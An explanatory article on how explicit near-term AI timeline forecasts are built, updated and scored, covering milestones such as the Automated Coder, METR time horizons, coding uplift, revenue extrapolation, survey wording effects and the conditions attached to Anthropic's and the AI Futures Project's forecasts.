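# Explicit near-term AI timeline forecasts: how to build, update, score and publish them, and why many forecasters do not

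## What an explicit timeline forecast is

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the programming at the company that built it. In an explicit forecast, the forecaster names this event (the milestone), lists the quantities its date depends on, gives a range for each, and states the rule for combining them. The result is a set of probabilities attached to dates, which can be compared with what happens. Anyone who doubts one of the numbers can replace it and work out the new date. Most people give looser estimates. A typical one is "Powerful AI may come soon", and no event could show it to be wrong because "powerful", "may" and "soon" are too vague.

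The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes such forecasts. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave dates for a milestone they call the Automated Coder. This is roughly an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
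|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

All three forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. The forecasts have since changed. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought that even the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, would likely arrive during 2027. The August forecasts are still useful to learn from because the three people used the same model and reached very different results.

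### Reading a distribution over dates

Each row of the table summarizes a probability distribution over when an event will happen, which may include some probability that it never does. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will have happened by the 10th percentile date, a 50% chance by the median and a 90% chance by the 90th percentile. Lifland's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder is October 2070, which means a 10% chance that it arrives after that date or never arrives.

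The mode is the most likely year, and people often mistake it for the median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster assigns 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 15% to 2029, and spreads the other 40% across later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and also say that the event will probably come after 2027.

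This confusion followed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during that year. People remembered the year in the title. Seven months after publication, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch-day post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had already reported that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

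Medians fall later than modes in this field because the distributions are skewed toward later dates. The event cannot happen before today, but it could be decades away. Lifland's median is 31 months after the 10th percentile and more than forty years before the 90th. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this is partly because growth in computing power and the research workforce is projected to slow over time. If the milestone is not reached during the years of fast growth, the remaining probability is spread over many slower years.

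Suppose AI development continues at full speed and there is still no Automated Coder by May 2030. Kokotajlo gave that outcome about a 10% chance and Lifland gave it a little under 50%, so it would favour Lifland's forecast by nearly five to one. It would not refute Kokotajlo's, because outcomes with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. A forecast of "soon" could not be compared with others this way, because it gives no probability for the outcome.

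Percentiles work equally well for a quantity on a fixed date, and such forecasts can be tested quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the difficulty of the software tasks the best AI would manage by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, a new model raised the measured figure from about five hours to about 12. With ten months still to run, Cotra judged the whole forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

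### The quantities behind the date

A variable is a quantity that changes over the period of the forecast, and a parameter is a fixed number that governs how it changes. Lifland and colleagues offer a model small enough to show both. Its variable is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so what AI contributes is the uplift minus 1, and the model has that quantity double at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. There are three parameters, given here with Kokotajlo's median guesses: uplift today (2), the doubling time (5 months) and the uplift that corresponds to the milestone (20). The rule is

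months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

With those guesses, the bracket is 19 ÷ 1, which is about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028, counting from August 2026.

A sceptic can now change the inputs and recalculate the date without knowing Kokotajlo's private reasoning. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, and using that figure moves the date earlier, to November 2027. The sceptic can also challenge the starting value. A study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had biased the figure downward. Starting from 1.2 with the same 5-month doubling time lengthens the wait to 33 months and moves the date to May 2029.

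The percentiles in the table come from a much larger simulation, the AI Futures Model. Each forecaster runs it with their own parameters, then uses judgement to adjust the results for what the model leaves out. The adjusted version is their all-things-considered forecast. Three more of the model's quantities often come up in arguments about timelines.

An AI's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve relating each AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this procedure. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not how long the AI works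 unattended. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

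**Effective compute** is the amount of computation used to train an AI, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same. This lets a forecaster put hardware and software improvements on a single scale. Its weakness is that it requires some way of measuring ability, and the AI Futures Project now calls the notion of training compute as a single number "increasingly fraught".

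**Research taste** is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AI that only writes code lets a laboratory run its experiments sooner, while one with research taste would also pick better experiments, so forecasters treat automated coding and automated research as separate milestones.

### Other ways of giving a date

Only a minority of forecasters use explicit models. Much of what the public hears about timelines comes from surveys, individual judgement, betting and forecasting sites, and the heads of AI companies.

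Surveys gather forecasts from many people, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The surveyors had asked a similar question a year before, so they could also see that the median had fallen by 13 years. When the same survey asked about the full automation of human occupations, the median was 2116. An occupation is presumably made of tasks, so it is hard to believe that the respondents held a worked-out view that both answers express.

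A well-informed person can do better than that by weighing arguments, including considerations that no model covers. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is a careful example. It argues that AI is unlikely to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation of AI research probably would not follow in time. It lowers the probability for that date accordingly. Kokotajlo credits this kind of intuition for an earlier, fairly successful set of predictions. However, readers cannot repeat the weighing, and sometimes the forecaster cannot either. In the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, one commenter claimed a position between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the claim after looking again and conceded that the views in question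 "aren't that stable on reflection".

Prediction markets and forecasting sites pool many such judgements and respond to news within days. On Metaculus, a large forecasting site, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do almost everything people can) went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. But a site has to define an event that someone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the resulting definition tends to be easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI, which makes the forecast date earlier. On prediction markets, someone who bets correctly on 2040 also has to leave their money tied up until then.

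Company leaders give the earliest dates, within one to four years as of early 2026. They have evidence that outsiders don't, including unreleased models and internal records of how much research AI is doing. They also raise money based on their expectations. The dates they give in interviews seldom come with a definition or a probability, let alone inputs, so outsiders can't separate private knowledge from salesmanship.

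### The case for breaking a forecast into parts, and the case against

An explicit model lets forecasters trace an error to a particular assumption and correct it, which they cannot do with a forecast based only on a feeling. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson built a model of AI automating AI research, which predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's settings. Computing power and software efficiency then grew faster than those settings allowed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), putting the newer data into the same model moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

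Readers can also trace disagreements between explicit forecasts to their sources. Kokotajlo's August median is 26 months earlier than Lifland's, and some of that gap comes from how far they trust their own simulation rather than from their views on AI. Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data, while Kokotajlo makes them just one month earlier. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60%. Knowing the source of a disagreement does not end it, however. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* observed that the forecasts had not converged as the dates approached, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

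The first objection to explicit forecasts is that a date like "November 2027" resembles a measurement, when the numbers behind it are often guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on data. Even the measured inputs are less precise than they appear. In a note for METR (2026), one of the time horizon work's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

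Errors in guessed inputs also compound. Suppose a forecast multiplies four inputs, each of which could easily be off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about four. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of sixteen. This might well happen when one person with a prior opinion about the answer picks every input. The AI Futures Project admits that its members may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs.

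Sometimes changing a single assumption shifts a forecast by years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo tried assuming that the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, rather than each doubling coming faster than the last. The forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Sarma and colleagues report that critics of earlier models have concluded that a few uncertain parameters may dominate the forecast, and that the calculation gives people who start with different beliefs about those parameters little reason to change their minds.

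Defenders of detailed models answer that a person who names a date by feel makes the same guesses without stating them. There is also some evidence that the bigger models are less fragile than their length suggests. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and finds that its conclusions are fairly robust to the change. Most of the uncertainty is about how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real work. The finding supports the model's structure more than its predicted date, since someone who disputes METR's estimates on those two points can reject both the simple model and the elaborate one.

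## Choosing a milestone that can be judged

A forecaster first has to choose which event to forecast, and how that event is worded can move the answer by decades. The best-known example is the 2023 survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. In both cases they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, yet the median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years.

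The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap can't be a fluke of one sample. The surveyors don't know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after thinking about truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and after naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task.

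The format of the question also mattered. The surveyors asked half the respondents for the years by which the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely it was to happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, even though the definition was the same. The 2047 figure gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. People forecasting alone can check for the same problem by naming their median year, then separately estimating how likely the event is by that year. If the second answer is 30% instead of 50%, their estimates conflict and they haven't yet settled on a forecast.

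### The milestones in use

Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development mostly use milestones from the AI Futures Project. The project began with the superhuman coder and has since added others. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses a looser milestone called "Minimal AGI". The lags in the table are rough estimates for a company that keeps its best model to itself at first.

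| Milestone | What would count as its arrival | Who could tell first | Lag before the public could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | An AI as productive as a company whose coders all matched its best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each | The company's engineers | Months |
| Automated Coder | An AI that, alone and on 5% of the company's computing power, codes as productively as today's human staff would without AI | The company's engineers | Months |
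| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An Automated Coder that also has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, on 1% of the computing power | The company's research leaders | Months, perhaps longer |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI that, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | The company, then employers in many fields | Weeks to months after release |
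| Minimal AGI | An AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do | Anyone with access | Weeks after release |

The coding and research milestones are hard to judge because they describe comparisons no company is likely to run. To test for an Automated Coder directly, a company would have to measure its engineers without AI and then measure the AI without its engineers. Layoffs would be a poor substitute, since a company might keep engineers it no longer needed, or dismiss them too early to save money. Coding uplift is easier to estimate, but a reader of the August forecasts pointed out that if AI multiplies what engineers produce, even by a very large factor, there is nothing to multiply without engineers. An uplift of 20 therefore doesn't prove that the AI could work alone. A forecaster who uses uplift to date this milestone should also name some evidence of independent work,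 such as a large project that AIs complete without any human writing or editing the code.

A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. *AI 2027* defined a Superhuman AI Researcher as a system that could match a company's best researchers even if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has required it only to match the best researchers. Forecasts of this milestone made in April 2025 and November 2026 are therefore about two different events, and some of the apparent change in the date comes from the easier definition.

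The choice between SAR and TED-AI matters even more, because people can agree about one and disagree widely about the other, and a forecast of "AGI" would hide where they disagree. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, largely on evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines expect the obstacle to come after that, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI. They could accept every number about Anthropic and still reasonably put TED-AI a decade later.

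Legg's milestone has a lower bar than TED-AI, since it requires the abilities of a typical person rather than those of top experts. Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001. Outsiders could check his milestone more easily than the others, because ordinary people can supply the tests. But someone has to decide how many failures to tolerate. An AI might outdo nearly everyone at mathematics and still misread a picture that a child would understand, and the word "typically" in his definition leaves unclear whether it would qualify.

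### Who gets to see the evidence

Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During those six weeks, anyone outside the company judging what the best AI could do relied on outdated information.

Outside inspectors only partly shorten the lag. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The public therefore has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

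Even people with access can disagree about whether a milestone has passed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

A milestone can be hard to judge even when its definition includes a number. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the threshold alongside METR's report and concluded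 that the company had probably met it already. The factor of two is precise, but people still have to use judgement to estimate the historical rate and decide whether AI caused the speedup.

### Anthropic's early-2027 prediction

In a March 2025 post about its recommendations to the White House science office, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such systems in an earlier essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work for days or weeks unsupervised, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

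That is vivid, but it would be hard to referee. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turned it into three claims about what the AI could do:

- advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would;
- do virtually all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory, in most relevant scientific fields;
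- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover a substantial share of that work in the US.

Redwood Research read "early 2027" generously as the first half of the year. If AIs obviously could not do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be clearly false. The result would be less clear if an AI satisfied the first claim but fell well short of the third. The first claim is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

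Redwood Research also had to interpret the probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the document Anthropic submitted said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027, which might mean 25%. The document also said that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which Redwood Research took to imply perhaps 80% by January 2029. Redwood Research settled on reading Anthropic's forecast as about 50% for early 2027, and put its own probability at about 6%.

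How much a miss would count against Anthropic depends on whether it meant 25% or 50%. If it meant 50%, a miss would favour Redwood Research's forecast by a little under two to one (94% against 50%), and a success would favour Anthropic's by about eight to one. If it meant 25%, a miss would barely distinguish the two forecasts. A company that leaves its probability vague can therefore take credit for a bold forecast if it succeeds and be penalised only for a cautious one if it misses.

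Redwood Research also wanted a way to judge the forecast before July 2027. It compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to end with powerful AI in March 2027, which showed what someone who believed that forecast should expect to see earlier. In this timeline, research engineers would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. AI would fully automate research engineering by December and all AI research by February 2027. Redwood Research itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March 2026 in this timeline, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast.

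It had some reason to build these checkpoints itself. Amodei's main interim prediction was that AI would soon write 90% of code, which is easy to picture but is a weak measure of progress. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

As of December 2026, the prediction is still open, though the "late 2026" part looks close to failing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei writing on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention, but might be able to in the near future. Amodei is the person best placed to know, and his statement comes close to denying that the first of the three claims has come true.

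On the other hand, progress seems to have been much faster than Redwood Research expected. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research had guessed that even engineers working ten times as fast might make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. By that conversion, November 2026 looks more like the timeline Redwood Research wrote for Anthropic than the one it wrote for itself. The conversion is rough, though, and the speed-up may not all have come through engineering. METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration, including the part not due to AI, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

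Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had already raised its probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The first claim now has a real chance of coming true by July 2027. The third probably won't, since even Lifland and colleagues, who are among the more bullish forecasters, give TED-AI only 35–65% by the end of 2027.

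### Conditions that can make a forecast unscorable

Many forecasts apply only if a condition holds. The survey's question about tasks assumed no major disruption to science, and the August forecasts for the Automated Coder assumed that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If the condition fails, the forecast is void, because the forecaster made no prediction for that case.

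A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it didn't, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown is more useful to it than one that includes a guess about its decision. The AI Futures Project chose its condition for similar reasons, but admitted that it had not been clear about it before August 2026. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none, so nobody can now say exactly what the earlier medians were conditional on.

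Conditions also tend to make a forecaster's record look better than it should. Suppose a forecast is conditional on no one slowing AI development, and someone does. If the milestone still arrives by the forecast date, the forecaster can fairly claim a success, since without the slowdown it would presumably have come at least as early. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster can declare the forecast void, so some failures drop out of the record while the successes stay in.

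Anthropic has now provided a practical test of these conditions. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down, but against a pause. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

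Read literally, the August condition has failed, because a leading company is going more slowly than it could. But the AI Futures Project's example of a slowdown was government intervention, and no government ordered this one. The November condition is harder to apply. The delay was certainly deliberate, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's modelling, however, the median effect on dangerous capabilities was only two or three days. If SAR does not arrive in 2027, the wording of the conditions could support calling the forecast either void or wrong.

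The delay may already have begun when Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November, nearly three weeks before Amodei's announcement. Outsiders can learn late that a condition has failed, just as they can learn late that a milestone has been reached. Anthropic's own prediction contains no such condition, so the delay does not excuse a miss, even though Anthropic caused it.

Forecasters can avoid most of this by publishing an unconditional probability next to the conditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, which anyone can score whether or not a slowdown happens.

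### A checklist for a milestone definition

- Describe something a person could observe. If the definition rests on a comparison nobody will run, name the evidence that will stand in for it.
- Say whom the AI has to match: a typical person, the company's current staff or the best in the world, and whether those people have AI tools of their own.
- List what counts, including whether physical work does, how reliable the AI must be, and how much computing power it may use.
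- Decide whether the milestone arrives when a company has the AI internally, when it releases the AI, or when employers adopt it.
- Name who will judge, what they will be able to see, and how long after the deadline they should wait for evidence to come out.
- Give a calendar date and a probability. "50% by 30 June 2027" can be scored, and "we expect it in early 2027" needs an interpreter.
- Say in advance how to treat partial success, such as an AI that automates AI research but not office work.
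- Put a size on any condition, for example "void if deliberate delays cost the leading company more than three months", say who estimates the delay, and publish the unconditional probability too.
- Include at least one checkpoint well before the deadline on which people who disagree about the final date would also disagree.
- If the definition changes later, give it a new name or recalculate the old forecasts under the new one.

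## Extrapolating a measured trend to a date

The simplest explicit forecast takes a quantity that has been growing steadily and asks when it will reach the level that counts as the milestone. It needs three inputs: the present level, the time the quantity takes to double, and the target. After n doublings the quantity is 2ⁿ times its present level, so the number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of target ÷ present, and

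time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present).

If the estimated doubling time is 50% too long, so is the forecast wait. Errors in the other two inputs matter less because the wait depends on the logarithm of their ratio. If the true target is twice as high as the forecaster thought, or the present level half as high, the wait is one doubling time longer, which is four months for a quantity that doubles every four months. Uncertainty about the target becomes a problem when it spans a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings.

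### Coding uplift

Kokotajlo's simple calculation from August 2026 applies this formula to uplift minus 1, with a doubling time of 5 months, and gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between measurements that differ widely. METR's range of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part in the trial. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4, which is probably too high, because staff were judging their own speed with their own company's product. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. That estimate covered all the labour in AI research, and the uplift for coding alone should be higher.

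The choice among these numbers greatly affects the forecast date. Starting from 4, the wait is 13 months, to September 2027. Starting from 1.04, it is 44 months, to April 2030. The forecaster subtracts 1 from each uplift, so 1.2 becomes 0.2 and 1.04 becomes 0.04, a fivefold difference even though the original uplifts look similar.

The doubling time comes from the same staff surveys. Over seven months, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. Lifland and colleagues consider this too fast because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend in capabilities. They estimate that if the trend had held, a model this good would have arrived after about a year instead of seven months, which gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months.

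If staff always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still right and only the starting level is wrong. If the overstatement grows over time, the estimated doubling time is too short. Suppose the true uplift in April was 2 and the earlier figure was accurate. Then uplift minus 1 doubled only twice in that stretched year, so the doubling time is about six months and Kokotajlo's date slips to late 2028. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys suggest.

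The forecast date depends least on the target uplift. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift at an Automated Coder at 32 in the median case, and using that figure instead of 20 makes the date less than four months later. Extrapolating uplift is attractive mainly because people disagree much less about how high it has to go than about where it stands today.

### Revenue

Another approach is to extrapolate the revenue of AI companies until it amounts to most of the world economy. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and set a target of $100 trillion. Reaching it requires a 5,000-fold increase, or 12.3 doublings. At that growth rate each doubling takes 5.9 months, so revenue would reach the target in six years, around the end of 2031.

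Anthropic, at least, grew faster than that in early 2026. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its annualized revenue had reached the $10 billion range and was still growing tenfold a year. At that rate, $10 billion becomes $100 trillion in four years, so the date moves up to early 2030 even though the calculation now starts from one company's revenue. By August, Lifland and colleagues expected Anthropic's growth to slow and put the current rate at 5-fold to 7-fold a year. At 6-fold, the same calculation gives a date in spring 2031.

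Nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI, but growth is so fast that the choice of target has a limited effect on the date. At 4.1-fold a year, cutting the target from $100 trillion to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 20 months. The bigger weakness is the assumption that this growth will continue. Every earlier technology sector that grew this quickly levelled off, and the AI Futures Project admits that there is "something silly" about assuming AI won't. It argues that AI could be the exception because in principle AI can do everything. That is a fair argument, but someone who doubts that AI will soon do everything has no reason to accept the extrapolation.

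Revenue can also rise when ability doesn't, for instance if a company moves computing power from research to paying customers. The August version of the method tries to link revenue to ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company will have when it first has an Automated Coder, which is a much nearer target than the whole economy.

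### Time horizon

Until August, the AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. To measure how long each task takes people, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, who have about five years' experience on average. It gives them the same instructions it gives the AI and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. METR then runs the AI six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits the curve that gives the horizon.

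The extrapolation can start from Mythos Preview in April 2026. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, reported that METR measured its time horizons as over 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. The two numbers are at least consistent with each other, since GPT-5's horizons had a similar ratio. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), copying from METR's report, lists those as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, and 5.5 times 3 hours is a little over 16 hours. The 80% figure is the safer starting value because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

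The target here is one work-year, or 2,000 hours, which is Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder. In April he lowered it from three years because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Going from 3 hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings. At four months each, that is about 37 months, which gives May 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is about 25 months, which gives May 2028.

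| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | December 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | August 2031 | January 2029 |

All of these targets are plausible. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed, and no experiment has settled the question. It is hard to answer partly because METR's tasks are easier than a job in ways unrelated to length. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are about as familiar with the project as a new hire. An AI that could do a year of that kind of work might still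 struggle in a company where nobody has written down what they want.

Errors in the measurements move the date much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move a date 37 months away by less than four months. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that shifts the date by only about five months. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which brings the date forward by about two months at most.

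METR may have used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler and Kokotajlo both noticed but ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those people would have finished faster than an average engineer, making the tasks look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

### Whether the doublings get faster

Growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before is superexponential. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take

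d × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] ÷ s months.

As n grows, the term (1 − s)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d ÷ s. With d = 4 and s = 0.1 that limit is 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit in before August 2029 and the horizon becomes infinite on that date. Since the horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, an infinite horizon would mean that the AI succeeds more than 80% of the time on tasks of every length.

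The result is very sensitive to s, which nobody can measure directly. The trend reaches a work-year after 31 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, after 18 months if each is 20% shorter, and after 58 months, in early 2031, if each is 10% longer. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date also makes the starting point and the target matter less, because that date depends on neither. The blogger titotal criticized a curve of this kind in the timeline model behind *AI 2027*.

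The main argument in favour, made by the AI Futures Project, is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Their horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. A more intuitive argument is that a two-year project calls for much the same planning and recovery from mistakes as a one-year project, so an AI that can manage the shorter one may need little new skill for the longer one. But these arguments only show that the curve should bend upwards at some point, not that it will do so before the horizon reaches a work-year. If it bends later, steady doubling gives the right date for that target.

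Until recently, at least, the historical data favoured steady doubling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date.

Since then the trend has steepened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from the April value, these doubling times put a time horizon of one work-year 61, 40 and 27 months away, respectively. The choice of years to extrapolate from therefore matters far more than any error ErnestScribbler found. Some of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

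Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but thought the speed-up was probably not the start of one. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to go to infinity. A more ordinary explanation was that in 2024 companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. They cannot keep increasing that spending so quickly once it makes up most of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, agrees and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 from its recent tenfold a year.

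Epoch AI, a research organisation, found evidence that fits this explanation. The three measures that accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. So the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

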